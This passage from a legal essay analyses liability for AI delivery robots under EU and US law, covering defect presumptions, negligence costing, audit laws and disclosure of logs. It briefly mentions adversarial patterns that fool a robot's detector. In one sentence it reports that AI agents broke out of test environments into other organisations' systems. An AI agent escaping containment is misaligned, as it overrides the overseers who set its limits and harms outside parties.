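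Article 11(1)(e) concerns whether a defect could be discovered, so a maker can't satisfy it by arguing that it knew about the weakness but nobody knew how to fix it. The lack of a fix is relevant earlier, when the court decides how much safety the public may expect. A maker that sold the robot knowing it had a weakness nobody could fix may even look worse than one that had overlooked the weakness.

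Article 18 lets member states keep existing rules that exclude the defence, provided they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. Finland and Luxembourg did not allow the defence under the 1985 law. Member states can also introduce new exclusions for specific categories of product in the public interest, so one with concerns about pavement robots could try to exclude the defence for them alone.

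### One flaw in every copy

In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice decided *Boston Scientific*, a case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. The manufacturer had found that devices in certain series might fail, and surgeons replaced some of them. Nobody proved that the removed devices were faulty. The court held that a device can count as defective if it belongs to a series with a potential defect, because a patient whose life depends on the device can't wait to find out whether it is faulty.

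Recital 30 of the new Directive adopts this idea. If a product belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective, a court may find it defective too without examining its condition. The recital introduces this rule by discussing products that carry an especially high risk, such as life-sustaining medical devices, so a court might hesitate to extend it to every delivery robot.

A claimant may hardly need the rule for trained models. One pacemaker in a series may have a leaking seal while others are sound, but copies of a model are identical. Given the same image and settings, every robot running the same version should therefore make the same mistake, apart from small differences between processors. In a fleet of 1,000 robots, a detector that can't recognise people in snow makes all of them dangerous, whereas a crooked camera that affects one robot in a thousand makes only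 one dangerous.

A second victim can therefore use the first victim's evidence if both robots had the same model, confidence threshold and type of camera. She still has to prove what caused her own accident, because the detector may have worked correctly that day and the remote supervisor may have steered the robot into her.

People whom the robot has not hit can't claim anything, even if an expert has proved the flaw. The patients in *Boston Scientific* had suffered an injury, because replacing the device required another operation. A pedestrian who learns that 1,000 robots in her city can't detect her in snow has suffered no damage that the Directive covers, even if she now takes a longer route to work to avoid them.

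## Reasonable care, compliance and legal protection for audited systems

An injured person who can't show that the robot was defective, or who wants to sue someone other than its maker, may still have a claim in negligence. The court then judges what the defendant did before the accident, given what the defendant knew or should have known. A maker that tested for months in every kind of snow would probably win, even if the robot was defective. A maker that never tested its robot was careless, but it would not be liable in negligence if testing wouldn't have prevented the injury.

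### What a reasonable maker does

Courts compare the defendant's conduct with that of a reasonable person in the same circumstances. Rane (2024) points out in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* that the average person can fall short of this standard, for example by occasionally texting while driving. Sincerely believing that one acted reasonably is not a defence. In the English case *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a man built a haystack near his neighbour's land and ignored repeated warnings that it could catch fire. It did, and the court rejected his argument that he had honestly followed his own judgment. Proof that a robot maker's engineers truly believed the detector was safe would likewise not be a defence.

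Courts also expect more of people with special skills, so a firm that trains pedestrian detectors must know what distribution shift is.

If liability depends on the maker's conduct, the claimant has a new argument in version (c), where retraining made the detector miss her. A careful maker would have run the old and new models on the same images and checked which people only the new one missed. If this maker compared only average accuracy, it was arguably careless. She still has to show that comparing the models this way would have prevented her injury. A careful maker might have released the new model anyway, since the 50 people it newly missed were offset by 50 it newly detected. Her case is stronger if the 50 people it newly missed had something in common. If most of them were wheelchair users, for example, a careful maker would have noticed and retrained the model again.

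### Tests, custom and standards as evidence

A robustness test is evidence both that the maker took care and that it knew what the test found. Suppose the maker's own report records that the detector's accuracy fell from 98% on dry streets to 89% in snow. The report proves that the maker looked for the problem, but if the maker then sold the robot for northern winters without changing anything, it also proves that the maker knew of the danger.

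This seems to favour makers that don't test, but US law removes much of that advantage by treating sellers as if they knew what reasonable testing would have revealed. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) extends the idea to warnings that an AI system produces. If the robot's logs show that the detector's confidence drops whenever snow falls, the maker can't credibly call a failure in snow unforeseeable, even if nobody read the logs. That is fair for a pattern anyone could find with a simple query, but would be less fair for one unusual reading among millions.

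Industry custom is the next source of evidence. If most robot makers test in winter, one that doesn't will have trouble explaining why. If none of them do, the maker will argue that it followed common practice. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) is the classic answer to that argument. Two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm because neither had a working radio receiver, and their crews missed weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Few tug owners supplied receivers at the time, but the court still held these owners responsible. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

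Custom therefore matters, but it does not settle the question. A trade's usual practice often reflects what experience has shown to be worth the cost, so a court needs a reason to demand more. Radios were cheap and already on sale. Winter tests for robots are also available, but whether they are worth the cost depends on how expensive they are and how much harm they would prevent.

Published standards work in a similar way. Mukherjee and Chang think a developer's documented use of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework could be powerful evidence of reasonable design. It seems weaker evidence for this robot, because the framework describes how to organise work on risk and sets no failure rate. A maker could follow it and still sell a robot that can't detect people in snow. A standard that specified the test would be better evidence, but the European standard on robustness is unfinished. Standards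 can also help a claimant. The draft ISO/IEC standard requires tests of meaningful combinations of disturbances, so a claimant injured on a snowy night could ask why the maker had tested snow and darkness only separately.

Complying with binding law also protects a maker only partly. US courts consider compliance when they judge a design, but they can still find the design defective. The compliance defence in the EU's Product Liability Directive covers only defects that exist because the maker obeyed a legal requirement. It would not cover a robot's inability to detect people in snow, because no law requires that defect.

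### The price of winter testing

Judge Hand later turned reasonable care into a formula, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden $B$ is smaller than the probability of harm $P$ multiplied by the size of the loss $L$:

$$B<P\times L.$$

The following figures for version (b), the accident in snow, are invented. Winter testing, including the retraining that follows, costs €400,000 a year and prevents four injuries that average €150,000 each. The expected harm is

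$$4\times 150{,}000=600{,}000\text{ euros},$$

which is €200,000 more than the precaution costs, so omitting it is careless.

The result depends on the estimate of four injuries a year. Suppose the maker's 1,000 robots each make 200 crossings a day and it snows on ten days a year. They then make two million crossings in snow each year, so four injuries is a rate of two per million. If the true rate is one per million, testing prevents two injuries worth €300,000, which is less than the cost of testing, and a reasonable maker could skip it. The break-even point is about 2.7 injuries a year.

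Few makers could tell which side of that point they are on. A clean record in 3,000 test crossings isn't enough to distinguish a rate of one injury per million crossings from a rate of two. Last winter's accidents help little either. If injuries occur independently, a fleet that averages four injured people per winter will injure two or fewer in about 24% of winters, while a fleet that averages two will injure four or more in about 14%. Experts for the two sides could therefore defend opposite conclusions from the same accident record.

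The size of the loss is also uncertain. Suppose the €150,000 average excludes deaths, and one injury in fifty is fatal. If the court counts a death as a loss of €3 million, the average rises to €207,000, and preventing two injuries a year is enough to justify the testing.

Uncertainty doesn't simply favour the maker, because the maker can reduce it. Suppose its honest estimate before winter is an even chance that testing would prevent four injuries and an even chance that it would prevent only one. The expected harm is then $2.5\times150{,}000=375{,}000$ euros, slightly less than the cost of the full programme. But suppose a pilot study for €40,000 would reveal which estimate is right. Half the time the maker would learn that the full programme is worthwhile and gain €200,000 from it, measured in harm prevented minus cost. The other half of the time it would stop after the pilot. On average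 the pilot is worth

$$0.5\times200{,}000-40{,}000=60{,}000\text{ euros}.$$

So a maker that didn't know the failure rate could reasonably have postponed the €400,000 programme, but not the pilot. A claimant should ask how the maker tried to measure the failure rate, as well as how it responded to the result.

### Whether skipping adversarial testing proves carelessness

Mukherjee and Chang argue that a developer's failure to carry out rigorous adversarial testing would be "strong evidence" of a breach of the duty of care. In adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, testers try to make a system fail before real attackers do. The argument has roughly three steps:

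1. Adversarial testing is recognised good practice. NIST's framework calls for testing to find vulnerabilities, and leading AI companies publicly committed to red-teaming in 2023.
2. Developers can afford it, and it leads to safeguards that are harder to get around.
3. A developer that omits it has therefore probably failed to take reasonable care.

The evidence for the first step comes largely from companies that build language models. A maker of pavement robots is in a different trade and can reply that it never made the commitments those companies did. A 2023 presidential order promoting red-teaming would have supported the argument, but the US government rescinded it in January 2025. Mukherjee and Chang maintain that red-teaming remains the industry standard of care. Even if they are right, the reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper* that a whole trade can be careless by doing too little also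 implies that a common practice can exceed what reasonable care requires.

The second step is convincing for printed patterns, the problem in version (a), because holding a few dozen of them in front of the camera takes only an afternoon. It is less convincing for attacks that need a laboratory and a copy of the model, because testing for them is expensive and a prankster is unlikely to attempt them.

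Causation is a bigger obstacle. Mukherjee and Chang cite research that found vulnerabilities in language models that had already undergone extensive red-teaming, and they leave causation outside their framework. Suppose testing had a 70% chance of revealing the weakness to the prankster's pattern, and the repair had a 60% chance of defeating that pattern. The chance that testing would have prevented the accident is $0.7\times0.6=42\%$. A US claimant who has to show that testing would more likely than not have prevented the accident would lose, even if the jury thought the maker extremely careless.

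"Strong evidence" is therefore a fair description when the attack was well known and a cheap test would probably have caught it, but it goes too far as a general rule. Such evidence is also irrelevant to the person injured in snow, who needs to show that the maker skipped a winter test.

### The care expected of a deployer

Negligence matters most in claims against deployers, because they usually did not manufacture the product and so have no product liability for it. A restaurant that uses delivery robots and the company that makes them must both take reasonable care, but this requires different things of each.

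With the figures above, each robot causes expected harm of €600 per winter. A restaurant with two robots is therefore responsible for about €1,200 of expected harm. Nobody could expect it to spend €400,000 on testing, but it can be expected to read the instructions, install updates and have someone answer the robots' alerts. If the manual warns against driving in snow, reasonable care requires keeping both robots inside for ten days unless that costs the restaurant more than €1,200. Even then, a court may not excuse a restaurant that ignored an express warning.

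A deployer may normally rely on the maker's claims about the robot until it has reason to doubt them. If a restaurant sends a robot out again after two residents have complained that it nearly hit them in the snow, the restaurant is in much the same position as the man with the haystack. The deployer's size also matters. A city that operates 200 robots and employs safety engineers could reasonably run its own winter trial before the robots start work.

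Deployers can't avoid the standard of reasonable care by blaming the machine. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its website's chatbot gave a customer false information. The tribunal based its ruling on negligent misrepresentation, finding that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, though Rane discusses the ruling as an example of how courts interpret promises. The tribunal also rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

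### Laws that reward testing and audits

Some legislators have tried to make the standard of care more predictable by giving firms legal protection in return for testing, compliance or an independent audit. With a defence, the firm wins if it proves it meets the conditions. With a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, the court treats the firm as careful unless the other side shows otherwise. The weakest protection only allows the court to take the audit into account.

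| Law or bill | Reward for the firm | Effect on an injured person's claim | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas AI act of 2025 | Defence if it finds its own violation through testing or review | None directly | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Colorado AI act of 2024 | Presumption of reasonable care if it complies | None directly | Colorado repealed it in May 2026 |
| California SB 813, first draft | Defence if certified | Could defeat the claim | Legislators replaced this version |
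| California SB 813, May 2025 | Presumption of reasonable care if certified | Could make negligence harder to prove | Legislators dropped the presumption |
| California SB 813, final text | An audit counts as relevant evidence | The court weighs the audit with everything else | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act mainly prohibits intentional misuse, such as developing AI to encourage self-harm. A firm has a defence if it discovers a violation through adversarial testing, or through an internal review while substantially following NIST's guidance or a comparable framework. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, so the defence protects a firm from the state's penalties but does not directly affect a pedestrian's claim for compensation.

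Colorado's 2024 act concerned discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, and its presumption likewise applied only in actions by the attorney general. According to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026), Colorado repealed and replaced the act on 14 May 2026, before its main duties had taken effect. As a result, no court ever applied the presumption. Firms must comply with the new law, which covers automated decision-making, from 1 January 2027. The state's law department has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adapt. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects that this statement doesn't bind the department (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The Chamber is right that a promise of lenient enforcement is much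 weaker than a defence, because the department can change its mind.

California's SB 813 came closest to limiting what injured people could recover. The law firm Pillsbury described its first draft as a "certification shield". Under that draft, private organisations approved by the attorney general would certify AI developers, giving them a defence against certain claims. By May 2025, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the defence had become a presumption of reasonable care in claims for injury or property damage. The presumption would apply if the certificate was valid when the injury happened, and a claimant could rebut it with contrary evidence.

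That presumption would have changed less than it seems. A claimant in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness, so courts start by assuming that the defendant was careful. The certificate would mainly have hurt claimants with thin evidence, whose cases it could have ended early. It should not have affected claims in strict product liability. The committee's analysis also predicted that the presumption might encourage people to sue, which is hard to follow because the presumption favoured defendants. Its other prediction, that trials would become more complicated, is more plausible, because the parties would have argued over whether the certificate covered the version of the software involved in the accident.

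The governor signed a much weaker text on 9 September 2026. The final wording, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit done to a standard identified under the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. No firm has to undergo an audit, and failing to follow a standard doesn't create liability by itself. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, also describes the scheme as voluntary.

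The state has until 2028 to write the criteria for approving auditors, so the rule may have little practical effect before then. The rule is also narrow, because the law defines a covered audit as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. Such an audit could confirm that a robot maker has a procedure for reviewing accidents without anyone testing the robot in snow. In that case, a court should give the audit little weight in version (b).

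A companion law, AB 1405, requires a state register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and, from that date, bars unregistered auditors from carrying out covered audits, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Illinois makes audits compulsory instead of rewarding them. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that a law signed there in July requires the major developers of the most advanced AI models to undergo independent audits every year.

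### Whether protection would pay for better testing

The case for rewarding audits is that liability alone can give makers too little incentive to take care. Under the Hand formula, winter testing is worth €600,000 a year and costs €400,000. But if only one injured person in three wins compensation, a maker that skips testing pays out €200,000 a year, half of what testing would cost. A legal reward might close that gap. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that outside assessors can have fewer conflicts of interest than a firm's own staff and bring more varied expertise.

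Protection from claims is worth most to firms that still injure people. A maker that pays for proper winter testing and prevents all four injuries has no claims about snow to defend. If a maker instead spends €50,000 on an audit of its paperwork, its robots still injure four people a year, but the certificate halves the number of successful claims and cuts its payments from €200,000 to €100,000. After the cost of the audit, the maker is €50,000 better off, while the victims' uncompensated losses rise from €400,000 to €500,000.

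These numbers are invented, and a demanding audit would give a different result. If the auditor refused a certificate until the robot had passed a winter trial, the maker would have to fix the detector to get protection against other claims, and the reward would work as its supporters intend. The reward's effect therefore depends on what the auditor tests and how willing the auditor is to fail a client.

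The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that it remains notoriously difficult to design evaluations that measure what the assessors intend. In a companion piece, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), it warns that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people. California's final law lets auditors take payment from the firms they assess, provided the fee does not depend on the result, so auditors still have an interest in keeping their clients. The 2025 version would have given auditors a better reason to be strict, by letting the state revoke an organisation's approval if a product it had certified caused significant harm. The final law's grounds for suspension include conflicts of interest and poor documentation, but not harm caused by an audited product.

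Dickinson objects more broadly to special rules for AI because large technology firms tend to shape them, having more to gain from the details than any individual voter has to lose. He prefers to leave accidents to general tort law, which applies to everyone. OpenAI supported both Californian laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared that states would set conflicting standards. The split suggests that the industry doesn't see audits as purely beneficial to it, and the final SB 813 gives OpenAI little protection in any case.

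California's final rule is better than the earlier drafts because it lets a court give an audit the weight it deserves. A court would give a lot of weight to a winter trial by an independent engineer and very little to a certificate about meeting minutes. But firms can't know in advance how much an audit will protect them, so fewer will buy one.

Legislators can also close the gap by helping more victims win compensation. If all four injured people recovered their losses, the maker would face €600,000 in claims and have a reason to spend €400,000 on testing even without a reward. In October 2026, a Democrat in the US House of Representatives proposed draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The EU had already considered and abandoned a law with a similar aim.

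### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make two parts of a claimant's case easier to prove. The directive would have kept negligence as the basis of liability, so claimants would still have had to show that someone was at fault.

Under the proposal, a court could have ordered a provider or deployer to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing damage. If the defendant refused, the court would have presumed a breach of the duty of care. The court would also have applied a rebuttable presumption that the breach caused the AI's behaviour if the claimant showed that the defendant broke a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI, and that the AI's output or failure to produce one led to her injury. For systems outside the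 high-risk class, this presumption would have applied only if the court considered the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

Suppose a restaurant sends its robot into the snow against the maker's instructions, and the robot fails to stop for a woman. The restaurant can argue that the detector might have missed her on a dry street too, and without the directive she has to disprove this. The directive would have required the restaurant to prove it if the conditions were met.

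The new Product Liability Directive has comparable rules on evidence, but only for claims about defective products. The withdrawn proposal would also have covered deployers who are not manufacturers, and could have helped with claims for losses that product liability excludes. If national law allowed the underlying claim, a bus company whose bus the robot had dented or a person who had suffered discrimination could have used it.

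The proposal had opponents in both the European Parliament and the Council. Parliament's internal market committee considered it premature and unnecessary (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). In February 2025, the Commission decided to withdraw it, citing a lack of agreement and calls for simpler digital rules (Sasdelli, *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*). It completed the withdrawal that October.

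Critics objected at once. CEPS's *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU’s AI strategy* (2025), from a Brussels think tank, argued that victims would lose protection and businesses would lose legal certainty. An aide to Axel Voss, the German centre-right politician who led Parliament's work on the proposal, argued in Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* that the directive would not have required any firm to change a product's design, because it would have applied only after harm occurred, though firms would probably have needed insurance. Even without such a requirement, liability influences design through the price of that insurance, and this influence is much of the reason for imposing liability.

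Voss and the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei asked the Commission to update the proposal and include it in a package of digital simplification measures, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*. The Commission didn't revive it, and the dispute came up again in a parliamentary debate on global AI rules on 22 October 2026.

Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said it had supported the directive but met "a big reluctance by the Council", where the national governments sit, and saw no prospect of a deal. He said the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake and wanted the directive back. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right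 member, replied that the EU already has a full set of rules in the AI Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Voss, who sits on the same side of the chamber as Kokalari, called for international inspections with mandatory testing and liability requirements, so the disagreement doesn't follow party lines exactly.

Kokalari's argument is weak on compensation. As Benifei pointed out in an interview shortly before the debate, fines under the AI Act can punish a firm without compensating its victims. Síkela's reference to the Product Liability Directive is a better answer, at least for a pedestrian injured by a defective robot, though the directive doesn't help her against a careless restaurant.

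Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, people hold the manufacturer liable, and that AI companies should face the same standard. The new Product Liability Directive largely does this, and reviving the 2022 proposal, which was about fault, would add little. She also wants liability rules to cover the testing and development of AI. This is a real gap, because a system at that stage may not yet be on the market or in service, and the Product Liability Directive may not apply to it.

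That gap became a practical concern by autumn 2026, after AI agents had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Risto Uuk of the non-profit Future of Life Institute described European lawmakers' worry that neither people nor businesses are fully protected when such experiments cause harm (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). The same concern applies when a robot maker tests an unfinished detector on a public pavement. If the prototype hits someone, that person may have to rely on national negligence law and prove that the trial was careless.

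## How records and missing records affect proof in court

Someone injured by a finished robot in the EU is in a better position than someone injured by a prototype. Article 9 of the new Product Liability Directive gives her a way to obtain the maker's records, and Article 10, on the burden of proof, gives her a way to win without them in some cases. No court has applied either article yet, because the directive covers only products released after 8 December 2026.

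### Obtaining the maker's records

The injured person first has to sue and present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, which is much less than proving it. A hospital report, a photograph of the robot at the scene and a witness who saw it fail to stop would probably be enough. If she then asks for disclosure, the maker must hand over the relevant evidence at its disposal, a right the AI Act does not give her.

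The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate. She could ask for the logs and camera images from the minutes around the accident, the detector version, and the winter test reports. A request for every email that mentions snow would probably fail, because the directive is meant to prevent non-specific searches.

The maker can't refuse outright to disclose evidence because it contains trade secrets. In recital 45, the European Union lists ways to protect them, such as restricting who may read a document, limiting the number of people at a hearing or releasing only a redacted version. A court could therefore let the claimant's expert examine the training data without letting a rival robot maker see it.

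The maker may also have to create documents by compiling or classifying what it already has, such as a list of all its robots' collisions in snow. It doesn't seem to have to run a new winter test. The court can require the maker to present evidence in an accessible and understandable form if the cost is proportionate. This matters because a robot that writes ten log entries a second produces about 26 million in a month.

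A maker can also ask for disclosure of the claimant's evidence if it shows that it needs that evidence to defend itself. It might ask for phone records that could show she was typing as she crossed, or earlier X-rays of an injury she attributes to the robot.

Article 9, however, applies only between the parties to a lawsuit. National law determines whether the claimant can obtain evidence before suing or from outsiders, such as the restaurant that used the robot. The article also covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", which excludes a log the maker has deleted.

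### When the court presumes a defect or its effect

The claimant still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Article 10 makes the defect and the causal link easier to prove through five presumptions, all of which the maker may rebut. The directive doesn't specify how to rebut them, so the last column gives plausible ways.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | How the maker could rebut it |
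|---|---|---|
| The maker failed to disclose evidence it had to disclose | Defect | Prove by other means that the robot was safe enough |
| The robot breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against this kind of damage | Defect | Prove that the robot was safe enough despite the breach |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances caused the damage | Defect | Prove an outside cause, such as a passer-by who shoved the robot |
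| The robot is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | Prove another cause, such as a fall before the robot arrived |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Dispute the difficulty or the likelihood, or prove the opposite |

The presumption for failing to disclose doesn't depend on intent, so it seems to cover a maker that searched carelessly as well as one that hid a file. It is hard to rebut because the best evidence of the robot's safety is often what the maker withheld.

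When a product breaches a safety requirement, its maker's chance of showing that it is not defective depends on the requirement. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the law requires, so a robot that breaks a rule on stopping distances is defective almost by definition. But a robot without a legally required logger may still be safe, and its maker has a real chance of proving it.

The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A robot that drives into an adult standing on an empty pavement at noon is almost as clear a case. The rule on obvious malfunctions could help the claimant in version (c), where the retrained model missed her, because she wouldn't have to compare the old and new models. It would help less in snow, where people also see badly, and least in the mirror case. Recital 46 describes obvious malfunctions as cases where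 the defect is undisputed, so courts may apply the rule narrowly.

Florida has a similar presumption. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that an appeals court there upheld a \$103 million award against Ford over a Mustang that exploded in 2017, even though the car had been modified.

The presumption for excessive difficulty matters most for machine learning, which recital 48 names as a source of technical complexity. The claimant has to argue that proof is too difficult, but she doesn't have to prove the difficulty or explain how the AI system works. She still has to show that a defect is likely. National courts often demand a high degree of probability, so an expert's estimate of a 60% chance of a defect would normally be too low. Under this rule it might be enough, although the directive doesn't define "likely".

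A maker could object that two facts can each be likely even when it is unlikely that both are true. If there is a 60% chance that the robot was defective, and a 60% chance that such a defect, if present, caused the fall, the chance that a defect caused the fall is only $0.6\times0.6=36\%$. A court can avoid this result by asking whether a defect probably caused the injury, which covers both facts.

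Good records make this presumption harder to obtain. If the maker of an auditable robot has disclosed a clear log, the camera images and a working copy of the detector, it can argue that proof is no longer excessively difficult. The claimant can also use these records as evidence.

### Whether AI Act duties count as safety requirements

A claimant can use the presumption that the robot was defective if she shows that it breached a mandatory safety requirement. Article 15 of the AI Act, on robustness, very probably qualifies, since it is mandatory and protects people's safety, among other things. But it is hard to show that a robot falls short of an "appropriate level" of robustness when no standard sets a failure rate. Until one does, using the presumption will often be no easier than proving the defect directly.

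The logging duty in Article 12 is easier to use because the robot either has an automatic logger or doesn't. Recital 46 expressly includes a product that lacks the means to log its operation when EU or national law requires them. A maker could object that the requirement must be intended to protect against the damage suffered, and that a logger doesn't stop a robot from hitting anyone. The objection has some force, because a recital can't override an article. But the legislators are unlikely to have chosen this example if a missing logger never counted, and logs help makers find dangerous flaws before they injure more people.

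The example covers only a robot that has no logger. If the robot recorded everything and the maker deleted the logs a week later, the maker may have broken its duty to keep them for six months, but that duty concerns the maker's conduct and is not a requirement for the product. The same is true of a deployer that fails to keep its logs. Missing technical documentation is a closer case, though a robot isn't obviously less safe because its files are incomplete.

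The AI Act's later start dates create another gap. A robot sold in 2027 will fall under the new liability rules, but the Act's logging and robustness duties won't yet apply, and the matching requirements for machinery are due only by August 2028. A claimant therefore can't rely on a breach of those duties and would need a safety requirement from some other law. Recital 46 mentions the EU's general product safety regulation, but that may not cover a robot sold only to businesses. The claimant can still use the other presumptions, and the lack of a log would help her argue that proof is excessively difficult.

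### The robot claim with and without records

Suppose a robot enters service on 1 September 2028, and on 1 March 2030 it hits a woman in snow and breaks her wrist. Assume that the machinery rules by then require the same logging as the AI Act.

| Step | With full records | With no records |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | She proves the broken wrist | She proves the broken wrist |
| Plausible claim | She presents a witness and photographs | She presents a witness and photographs |
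| Disclosure | The maker hands over logs, images, tests and the detector | The maker refuses or has nothing to hand over |
| Defect | She proves it with the records | The court presumes it if the maker refused to disclose or the robot lacked a required logger; otherwise she must show an obvious malfunction, or a likely defect and excessive difficulty |
| Causal link | She proves it from the log, or shows that the injury is typical of the defect | She shows that the injury is typical of the defect, or that the link is likely and excessively difficult to prove |
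| Rebuttal | The maker must disprove whatever the court presumed | The maker must do the same without a log |

If the claimant has full records, her expert can run the stored camera image through the detector, which returns "no person". The winter test report shows 89% accuracy in snow, and the robot fails in 40 of 100 restaged crossings. She can use this evidence to prove the defect without relying on any presumption. The log also shows that the robot never braked, so causation is straightforward to prove.

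The same records could defeat her claim. If the log shows that the robot detected her six metres away and stopped, she may have slipped on the ice and fallen against it. Because the maker controls the log, her expert should still check it against the raw images and any passer-by's video.

If records are missing, the claimant's chances depend on why. If the maker has them and refuses to disclose them, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes causation when the damage is typical of "the defect in question", but after a refusal that defect may be unknown. The court should then use the defect she alleged, a failure to detect people in snow, because otherwise the maker would gain from refusing.

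If the robot never had a required logger, the court also presumes a defect, and the maker has to show without any record of what the robot did that it was safe.

The claimant is worst off if the maker deleted the log on schedule before she complained. The presumption for non-disclosure probably doesn't apply then, because the maker can't disclose a log it no longer has. The directive doesn't deal with deletion, so she would depend on national rules about lost evidence. If those rules don't help, she has to use witnesses, other accidents and restaged crossings to persuade the court that a defect is likely. Her lawyer should write to the maker within days of the accident and ask it to preserve the data.

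### How long she has to sue

Two time limits apply. Under Article 16, she has a limitation period of three years to sue, starting on the day she knew, or should reasonably have known, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable firm. If she first learns from a newspaper on 1 June 2031 that the detector is unreliable in snow, and could not reasonably have found out earlier, the three years start no earlier than that day. Under Article 17, her right to compensation ends ten years after the robot reached the market or went into service, unless she has already sued. This expiry period runs even if she knows nothing.

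| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2028 | The robot enters service and the ten-year expiry period begins |
| 1 March 2030 | The robot breaks her wrist |
| 1 September 2030 | The six-month minimum for keeping the log ends |
| 1 June 2031 | She learns of the defect and the three-year limitation period begins |
| 1 June 2034 | The limitation period ends |
| 1 September 2038 | The expiry period and the duty to keep technical documentation both end |
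| 1 September 2053 | The extended expiry period for injuries that are slow to emerge ends |

The maker may therefore delete the log three years and nine months before her deadline. Even if she had known everything on the day of the accident, her deadline would have been March 2033, two and a half years after the maker could lawfully delete the log.

The expiry period can also be harsh, because it starts when the product goes on the market, not when the accident happens. If the same robot hits somebody on 1 August 2038, that person has one month to sue, unless a substantial modification has restarted the ten years. The 25-year period helps only people who couldn't sue earlier because their injury was slow to emerge, and the AI Act doesn't require the maker to keep even the documentation for the last fifteen of those years.

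A longer minimum retention period for accident logs would close most of this gap and require little extra storage. At ten entries per second, the five minutes around a collision produce 3,000 entries. A rule could require makers to keep those entries for the limitation period without making them store years of logs from uneventful deliveries.

### What an expert could prove in three invented accidents

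The directive's rules respond to a problem that Fernández Llorca and colleagues had examined before the directive existed. They devised hypothetical accidents involving machines close to commercial use, where the victim had no contract with the firm and no insurance scheme would automatically pay. They asked what an expert could prove if the defendant cooperated. In the first accident, the expert could show that a cleaning robot had failed to detect a stroller but could not rule out other causes.

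In their second example, a delivery drone is landing outside a house when a child runs towards it. The drone hits the child, loses stability and crashes into a parked car. The expert would first look for the child in the drone's list of moving obstacles. If the child isn't listed, the family has evidence of a defect. If the child is listed, the expert needs the wind measurements, the planned route and the commands to the rotors to find out why the drone didn't abort the landing. With all these records, the expert could reconstruct the accident, but this may be impossible if a single model turns sensor data directly into rotor commands.

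The weather also makes fault harder to assign. Conditions were good enough when the operator launched the drone but worsened on the way, so the maker might be at fault for providing no self-diagnosis, or the operator for not calling the drone back.

The third case is a school that uses robots to help autistic children with social skills. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe three kinds of harm:

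- a robot fails to perceive a child with darker skin and hits the child
- a robot reacts wrongly to an autistic child's unexpected movement and hits the child
- another child, who plays with a robot in free time, becomes dependent on it and withdraws from people

The provider may argue that nobody could have foreseen how the robot would behave, because it adapts to each child. For the two collisions, an expert can check whether the robot detected the child. The child's dependence on the robot can't be checked at a single moment, so an expert would presumably need months of interaction records, and would still have to separate the robot's influence from everything else in the child's life.

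Fernández Llorca and colleagues concluded that the law should ease the victim's burden of proof. The directive now does this in several of the situations that concerned them. Courts can order the maker to produce the logs and documents that the study assumed an expert would have. A family that can't explain the drone's single model can argue that proving a defect is excessively difficult and show instead that one is likely. The maker also can't use the robot's ability to learn as a defense.

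Someone still has to pay the expert, although clearer disclosure may reduce the bill. The directive does not require a drone maker to design its software so that an expert can follow each step. And if the drone operator's carelessness about the weather caused the harm, the family has to sue in negligence, where none of these presumptions applies.

### Lost evidence in US courts

A US claimant has stronger tools for getting records but, in federal court, usually a weaker remedy when records are missing. During discovery, before trial, each side can demand relevant documents, data and testimony from the other. If a party disobeys a discovery order, Rule 37(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the judge treat disputed facts as established or even enter a default judgment, in which the party loses without a trial on liability.

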